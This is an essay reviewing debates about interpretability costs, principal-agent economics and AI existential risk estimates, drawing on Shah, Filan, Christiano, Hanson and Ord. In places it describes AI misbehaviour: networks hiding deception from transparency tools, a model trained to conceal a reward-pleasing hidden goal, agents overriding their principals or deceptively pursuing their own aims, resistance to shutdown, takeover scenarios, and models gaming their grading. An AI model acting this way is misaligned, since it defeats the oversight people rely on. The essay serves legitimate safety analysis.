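In the comments under Filan's post, Shah roughly compared the cost of training an ImageNet classifier with the cost of understanding one. Training cost about $50. Understanding had taken perhaps ten person-years, or $2.5 million at $250,000 a year, which is 50,000 times as much. Shah suggested that counting researchers' time on the training side might halve this ratio, counting the cost of tuning might halve it again, and counting the cost of collecting data might reduce it tenfold. With all three adjustments,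 understanding would still cost 1,250 times as much as training.

Filan accepted that even a hundredfold cost was probably too high, but expected later efforts to be cheaper because the Clarity team had learned what to look for. Filan also pointed out that training cost grows faster than network size, and estimated from the scaling laws available at the time that it rises as the number of weights to the power 1.6. A network ten times larger would then cost 40 times as much to train, so the cost of understanding it could also rise fortyfold without making the ratio worse. Shah found the estimate reasonable but still doubted that understanding would scale that well. The later Chinchilla correction strengthens Filan's argument, because it implies that a network ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute.

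Shah also expected a superhuman system to use concepts that people lack, and Filan conceded that this would probably make the work harder. Shah thought any simplified description of a part would leave out details, and that the missing details could hide a danger. Filan suggested retraining each part to fit its description more closely, so that remaining errors would more likely reduce performance than cause a catastrophe. Filan thought mechanistic transparency "quite difficult to achieve but not impossible", and wanted more people to try because so few had. *Zoom In* was the most convincing evidence Filan knew of that it could work, though not completely convincing.

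Shah thought several other ways of preventing a catastrophe were more plausible, including regulation, safety tests and impact measures, but he expected partial understanding to help with some of them. For instance, researchers could train a weak system that they expected to be deceptive and then look inside it to show that it was.

Developers who understood most of a network might still miss the dangerous part. In a discussion of *Zoom In* on LessWrong, one reader worried that researchers would explain 95% of the weights but miss something important, such as deception, in the other 5%. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had posted the link, thought this unlikely to happen by accident, because something as large as deception would probably stay hidden only if the network were actively obscuring it. Hubinger therefore proposed using transparency tools during training to keep a network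 from becoming deceptive. Training could instead produce a network that merely looks safe when inspected with the tools, but Hubinger expected that to be easier to deal with than a network that was deliberately hiding something.

Another reader was less sure that important computations would be easy to find by default, giving the example of a network that tracks a sequence of states in a tangled way. Hubinger's proposal also depends on the tools working before the network becomes deceptive. If they miss the early signs, the network may already be hiding its aims by the time anyone looks.

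### Circuits in language models

Large language models were a much harder test of Shah's forecast. Most of their neurons seemed polysemantic, so researchers began training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. Google DeepMind's interpretability team put less effort into this method in 2025, after disappointing results on practical tasks. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists the team's report on those results and a later post by Neel Nanda and colleagues, "A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability". Nanda, who led the team, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely but now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. By then Shah was also working on safety at DeepMind.

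At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) took a related approach further in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a set of more interpretable features to replace a language model's neurons. For a given prompt, they could then graph which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer. The graphs were too large to read, so they kept only the most influential parts. This typically removed nine tenths of the features while reducing the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

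The graphs are hypotheses, because the substitute may work differently from the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues tested them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) by changing features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's smaller models. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", apparently after an internal step that represented Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". This is close to the test that Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020, except that it alters activations instead of weights.

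The method was still far from what Filan had wanted. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the substitute on its own in a small test model, it matched the original's next word only half the time, on prompts chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. The graphs also left out how the model decides which earlier words to draw information from. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases they saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). To know what a system will do in untested situations, a developer would need to understand much more than one prompt at a time.

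Partial understanding proved useful in roughly the way Shah had suggested. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue the hidden goal of pleasing the models that score its answers. Claude was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, but the researchers found features for it inside the model.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to fully understand models. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as investigating the causes of bad behaviour and catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down. Catching unwritten reasoning is becoming more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps. One tool for this is the Jacobian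 lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. An improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, described in *Circuits Updates* (2026), recovers the intermediate steps more reliably but does not explain the whole mechanism.

So far Shah has been right that developers would not reach full mechanistic transparency for their most capable systems. His reason, that the effort required would grow faster than the network, looks less certain. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the early evidence misled the field. Cammarata attributes the confusing neurons in InceptionV1 mainly to flaws in its design and to weak tools, rather than to superposition. After later design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in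 the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. If that is right, a network's design can matter more than its size, and Filan's hope of making networks easier to understand without making them perform worse looks more realistic.

Cammarata also reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the larger argument a working hypothesis. The argument drew both praise and scepticism from other researchers. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that neurons in language models are active on few inputs, can be described briefly and respond predictably. AI agents wrote the descriptions, so Shah's estimate in person-years is a poor guide to how much human labour such work will need in future.

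Describing every neuron would still not explain how the neurons work together. One of Filan's readers raised this problem in 2020 by quoting another AI alignment writer, Wei Dai. Dai expected that a human-level system trained only for capability would contain so many interacting modules that no team could follow them, like "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence".

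## How likely a catastrophe is

The more harm such a system could do, the more it matters that nobody can follow it. Issue 88 of the Alignment Newsletter led with a dispute about how much harm that might be, between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, and the economist Robin Hanson.

In 2019 Christiano had described a two-part AI catastrophe that does not begin with one machine suddenly taking over. In the first part, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can learn by trial and error how to get Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot learn that way whether Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers, police forces reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security, and people gradually lose control over where society is going. In the second part,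 some AI systems come to seek influence, because patterns that expand their own influence tend to spread, like the demons in Wentworth's post. Eventually many systems fail at once and people cannot recover.

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this did not fit what economists know about agents, people paid to act for others.

### Why agents earn rents

Economists call the person who hires an agent the principal. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give the example of a gold mine owner, the principal, who gets $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 if not. A miner who works hard finds gold two times in three, and one who shirks finds it one time in three. The owner cannot see how hard the miner works, so a flat wage gives the miner no reason to make an effort, but a bonus for finding gold can provide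 one.

Suppose that working hard costs the miner the equivalent of $30 (an invented figure). A bonus of $w$ dollars is large enough if

$$\tfrac{2}{3}w - 30 \ge \tfrac{1}{3}w, \quad \text{so} \quad w \ge 90.$$

With a $90 bonus, the hard-working miner earns $60 on average for $30 worth of effort. The other $30 is an agency rent, which the miner gets only because the owner cannot watch the miner work. The owner's average profit still rises from $1,000 to $1,440, compared with $1,470 under perfect monitoring.

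Hanson thought it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the work that agents do, so that if AI agents did twice as much, people would lose about twice as much to imperfect agents and still come out ahead. He read Christiano as predicting that the losses would grow so much faster than the benefits that people would be far worse off than without AI, and he knew of no support for this in the literature. Economists have found that many things make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions, noisy results and coordination between agents, but not that cleverer agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest.

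Hanson's example was a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that more capable ministers would leave the child worse off, and Hanson suspected the child would be better off. He added that even if AI agents turned out to be unusually hard to manage, it would not make sense to work on the problem so long before anyone knew the details.

### Carlier and Davidson's reply

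Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in the post that Shah highlighted. They first asked Christiano whether his scenario needed unusually high rents, and he said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich. People might also be richer, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future and could lose a conflict with those systems. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict.

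Agency rents are too narrow a measure of the danger. If the miner saves up the bonuses, buys a gun and shoots the owner, the owner suffers a great loss, but the agency rent is still $30. Economists' models estimate how much an agent can gain while doing a task, not what the agent does with the gains afterwards. This is the most convincing part of the reply, though it also means the models offer Christiano little support.

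In the older scenario of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, by contrast, the AI system causes the catastrophe while carrying out its task, and the rents would be enormous. Carlier and Davidson answered that in most models this danger is ruled out by the assumption that the principal knows every action the agent could take. In an example they took from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it finds a very fast catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that one could easily write a model in which the principal unknowingly rewards the agent for killing everyone. He thought economists might have paid little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate.

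The models in Hanson's literature also rarely have an agent who is cleverer than the principal. The agents may be perfectly rational, but the principals usually are too. Carlier and Davidson searched at length and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists are usually more interested in agents who are less rational than the principal, such as a customer who makes mistakes when dealing with a firm.

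Finally, small changes in the assumptions can overturn the results. If the mine's owner can fine the miner, a $60 bonus for finding gold and a $30 fine for finding none together give the same incentive to work hard, but the miner's average pay falls to $30 and the rent disappears. The post also stated at first that AI agents *will* get some rents. Carlier and Davidson changed this to *could* after Wei Dai pointed to a standard model with imperfect monitoring and no rent.

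They were less impressed by Stuart Armstrong's objection that the literature assumes someone can enforce the contract. They agreed that people might be unable to hold a very powerful AI system to an agreement, but expected people to stop using AI systems if that happened. One reader doubted that people would notice in time.

Hanson was not persuaded. In the comments he wrote that he had only placed the burden of proof on those who think AI is a special case, and that one can accuse any theory of depending on its assumptions. He also argued that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do, so economists would have had good reason to include this unawareness in their models if models without it explained real cases badly. Carlier and Davidson replied that a few such models exist, but that economists learn little from them because the conclusions follow directly from the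 assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand. Carlier and Davidson conceded that the Bostrom–Yudkowsky scenario requires far more unawareness than ordinary cases do, which counts against it if one judges by past experience.

Shah wrote in issue 88 that Hanson's critique had confused him for a while, and that the post "pretty conclusively refutes" the claim that arguments for AI risk conflict with the literature. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve Hanson's example of the child monarch, because nobody had a good model of whether a weak principal does better or worse as the available agents become smarter.

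Researchers have since started to study AI agents in these terms. In a comment under Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson, who wrote *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), reported that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Rauba and colleagues apply the economists' framework to systems in which one language model assigns subtasks to others. The supervising model cannot see everything the others have read or how they reached their answers, and in some experiments models have deceptively pursued aims of their own. Rauba and colleagues recommend economists' remedies, including better monitoring and tests that distinguish superficial from robust alignment. This work suggests that AI agents do create principal-agent problems, but it provides no estimate of how large the rents will be.

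### Precedents for sudden change

Carlier and Davidson thought military security might be a closer analogy than employment, since guards have sometimes killed the rulers they were supposed to protect. Issue 90 covered two other attempts to learn from history.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for technologies that had suddenly jumped ahead of their previous trend. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the flight speed record by as much as 19 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Penicillin did not put the decline in US syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of its trend. Nicholas, who summarised the work for the newsletter, concluded that jumps are rare and that small ones are more common than large ones. AI Impacts had chosen cases where a jump seemed possible, so jumps are probably less common in technology generally than in those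 cases. Nicholas was also unsure how relevant the cases were to AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether a small group could take over much of the world with only a modest technological lead. He argued that Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro had done something similar in the Americas, as had the Portuguese, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time. He attributed their success to better technology and strategy. If a modest lead was enough for them, it might also be enough for a coalition of AI systems.

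Matthew Barnett, who summarised the post, thought Kokotajlo had the wrong cause. Many historians hold that American civilisations fell mainly because their people had no immunity to European diseases. Barnett thought this also helped explain why the Portuguese captured only ports. The objection considerably weakens the two most dramatic precedents. Barnett concluded from them instead that researchers should consider whether AI systems might use a pandemic to kill many people.

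### The argument of *The Precipice*

Toby Ord's The Precipice is about existential risks, which he defines as risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would a permanent dystopia or a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover. The title refers to the present period, in which people are powerful enough to destroy themselves but not yet wise enough to avoid it.

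Ord considers natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes small, mainly because humanity has already survived them for so long. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping out the species each century, the chance of lasting this long would be

$$0.99^{2000} \approx 0.000000002,$$

or about 1 in 500 million. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, it would be about 82%. One weakness in this argument is that only a surviving species can look back on its record. Fossils help here, because they show how long other species lasted, and a typical mammal species survives for about a million years. No such record exists for nuclear weapons or AI.

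Shah (2020), in *[AN #93]* compared Ord's argument about AI to the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Ord begins with the rapid progress of deep learning and with surveys in which experts thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at almost everything, would more likely than not arrive within a century. He then argues that nobody knows how to specify the right reward function for such a system, even by learning it from human behaviour. If developers got it wrong, people would be competing against a more intelligent adversary. They could not count on switching it off, because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal.

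Ord argues that researchers might build something that would kill them, because the decision may fall to whoever is most optimistic, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A researcher might also accept the danger knowingly, because the personal rewards are large and most of the risk falls on other people.

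Shah found the argument more persuasive because of an endnote in which Ord imagines the system using model-based reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns to predict the results of its actions and plans with those predictions, so it could work out that being switched off would stop it from reaching its goal. A model-free agent normally has to try something several times before it learns to repeat it, so it is less clear how it would start doing anything new. Shah thought the two methods were probably similar in practice, but that the planning agent was much easier to reason about.

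Ord also discusses risk factors, which make other catastrophes more likely without being existential catastrophes themselves. A war between great powers is one, because it could push governments to use dangerous weapons or AI systems. Suppose, to invent an example, that there is a 20% chance of such a war and that it would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 15%. The possibility of war would then add one percentage point to the total risk, ten times what Ord attributes to nuclear war directly.

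The book also recommends working first on the risks that could strike soonest, since later ones can wait. It gives priority to sudden risks too, because support for action will not build up as they approach, and to risks that come without smaller disasters as a warning, because people tend to neglect them.

### Ord's estimates

Ord gives his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from each source within the next hundred years.

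| Source | Chance |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
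| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

The AI estimate combines a 1 in 2 chance that AGI arrives this century with a 1 in 5 chance that it then leads to an existential catastrophe:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{5} = \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is about 18%, close to Ord's rounded total. AI makes up more than half of that total. Ord warns that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

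Shah compared Ord's AI figure with two others. Christiano had estimated that AI would reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, which could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Ord's figure is slightly more pessimistic because it covers only this century, while Christiano's covers all time. Shah's own estimate was also 1 in 10. It covers all time too, and it assumes no extra effort from people who work to protect the long-term future. That effort would presumably lower the risk. Ord's figures already allow for the precautions he expects people to take.

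Shah warned against reading much into these differences. He had probably chosen 10 partly because it is a round number, and he did not trust himself to tell a chance of 1 in 5 from one of 1 in 20 on a question this complicated. If the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe were 1 in 20, the AI risk would fall to 1 in 40 and Ord's total to about 1 in 9. Still, Shah was glad that people had begun to give numbers, even made-up ones, because they make it easier to find the important disagreements. He particularly wanted estimates from people who disagreed more, such as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.

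Overall he enjoyed the book more than he had expected. He liked the comparisons between risks and Ord's care in separating what is known from what is not. He thought the book read more like a research paper than a popular book.

### COVID-19

*The Precipice* came out as a pandemic was spreading. The World Health Organization first called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, the day Shah posted issue 90. Issues 90, 92 and 93 do not mention the disease, although issue 90 includes Barnett's remarks about epidemics. LessWrong readers were discussing the disease heavily. On 8 March, less than two hours after one user announced the book's publication, another opened a discussion thread on the coronavirus. The thread drew 378 comments, compared with two on the announcement. Other users asked how to disinfect a rental car and whether masks worked, and tried to estimate how many people in the San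 Francisco Bay Area already had the virus.

Ord's estimate for natural pandemics covers only those that would destroy humanity's potential, so COVID-19 did not test it. A disease can kill millions of people without coming close to that. His figure for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher, because someone who designs a pathogen can try to combine traits that rarely occur together in nature. Defence may also be difficult. In issue 88 Shah had summarised a paper by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe about whether researchers should publish work that could help attackers. Software companies can usually fix a known security flaw quickly, but a defence against a new virus may be hard to find and distribute, so it seems better to keep the method of making the virus secret.

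Ord saw the outbreak as a reason to prepare for worse. On 6 March the Guardian published an extract from his book, *Why we need worst-case thinking to prevent pandemics*, in which he argued that governments should plan for extreme cases as well as likely ones. He also complains in the book that the body supporting the international ban on biological weapons has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), he wrote that COVID-19 had exposed how badly institutions handle a global threat, but had also brought better vaccine technology and more interest in protections such as cleaner indoor air.

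### Later estimates

In a series of blog posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord provides too little evidence for several of his estimates, including those for climate change and engineered pandemics. The criticism is fair in that the estimates are judgments, which readers cannot recalculate from data. Ord presents them as judgments, but numbers in a table can easily look more solid than the reasoning behind them.

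A forecasting tournament in 2022 produced lower figures than Ord's. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reported that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the chance of extinction from AI at 3%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave medians of 1% and 0.38%. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, so some of the gap with Ord comes from the definition. The gap between the two groups is harder to explain, since they exchanged arguments for months and still disagreed. Nobody knows whether skill at forecasting a year or two ahead carries over to forecasting 80 years ahead.

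In 2024 Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen because the worst emissions paths had become less likely. He thought the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He saw some changes that raised the risk from AI and others that lowered it. The leading systems were now language models, which learn from human writing, instead of the game-playing agents he had in mind when writing the book. Companies were racing each other harder, but governments had also begun to take the risk seriously.

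Christiano has become much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported that month in *'Sock puppets'*. This is hard to compare exactly with his earlier 10%, because "high" is not a number and a takeover might not destroy everything of value. Still, the new warning covers only three years, while the earlier estimate covered all of the future. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading, which is similar to the first part of the scenario that Hanson criticised.
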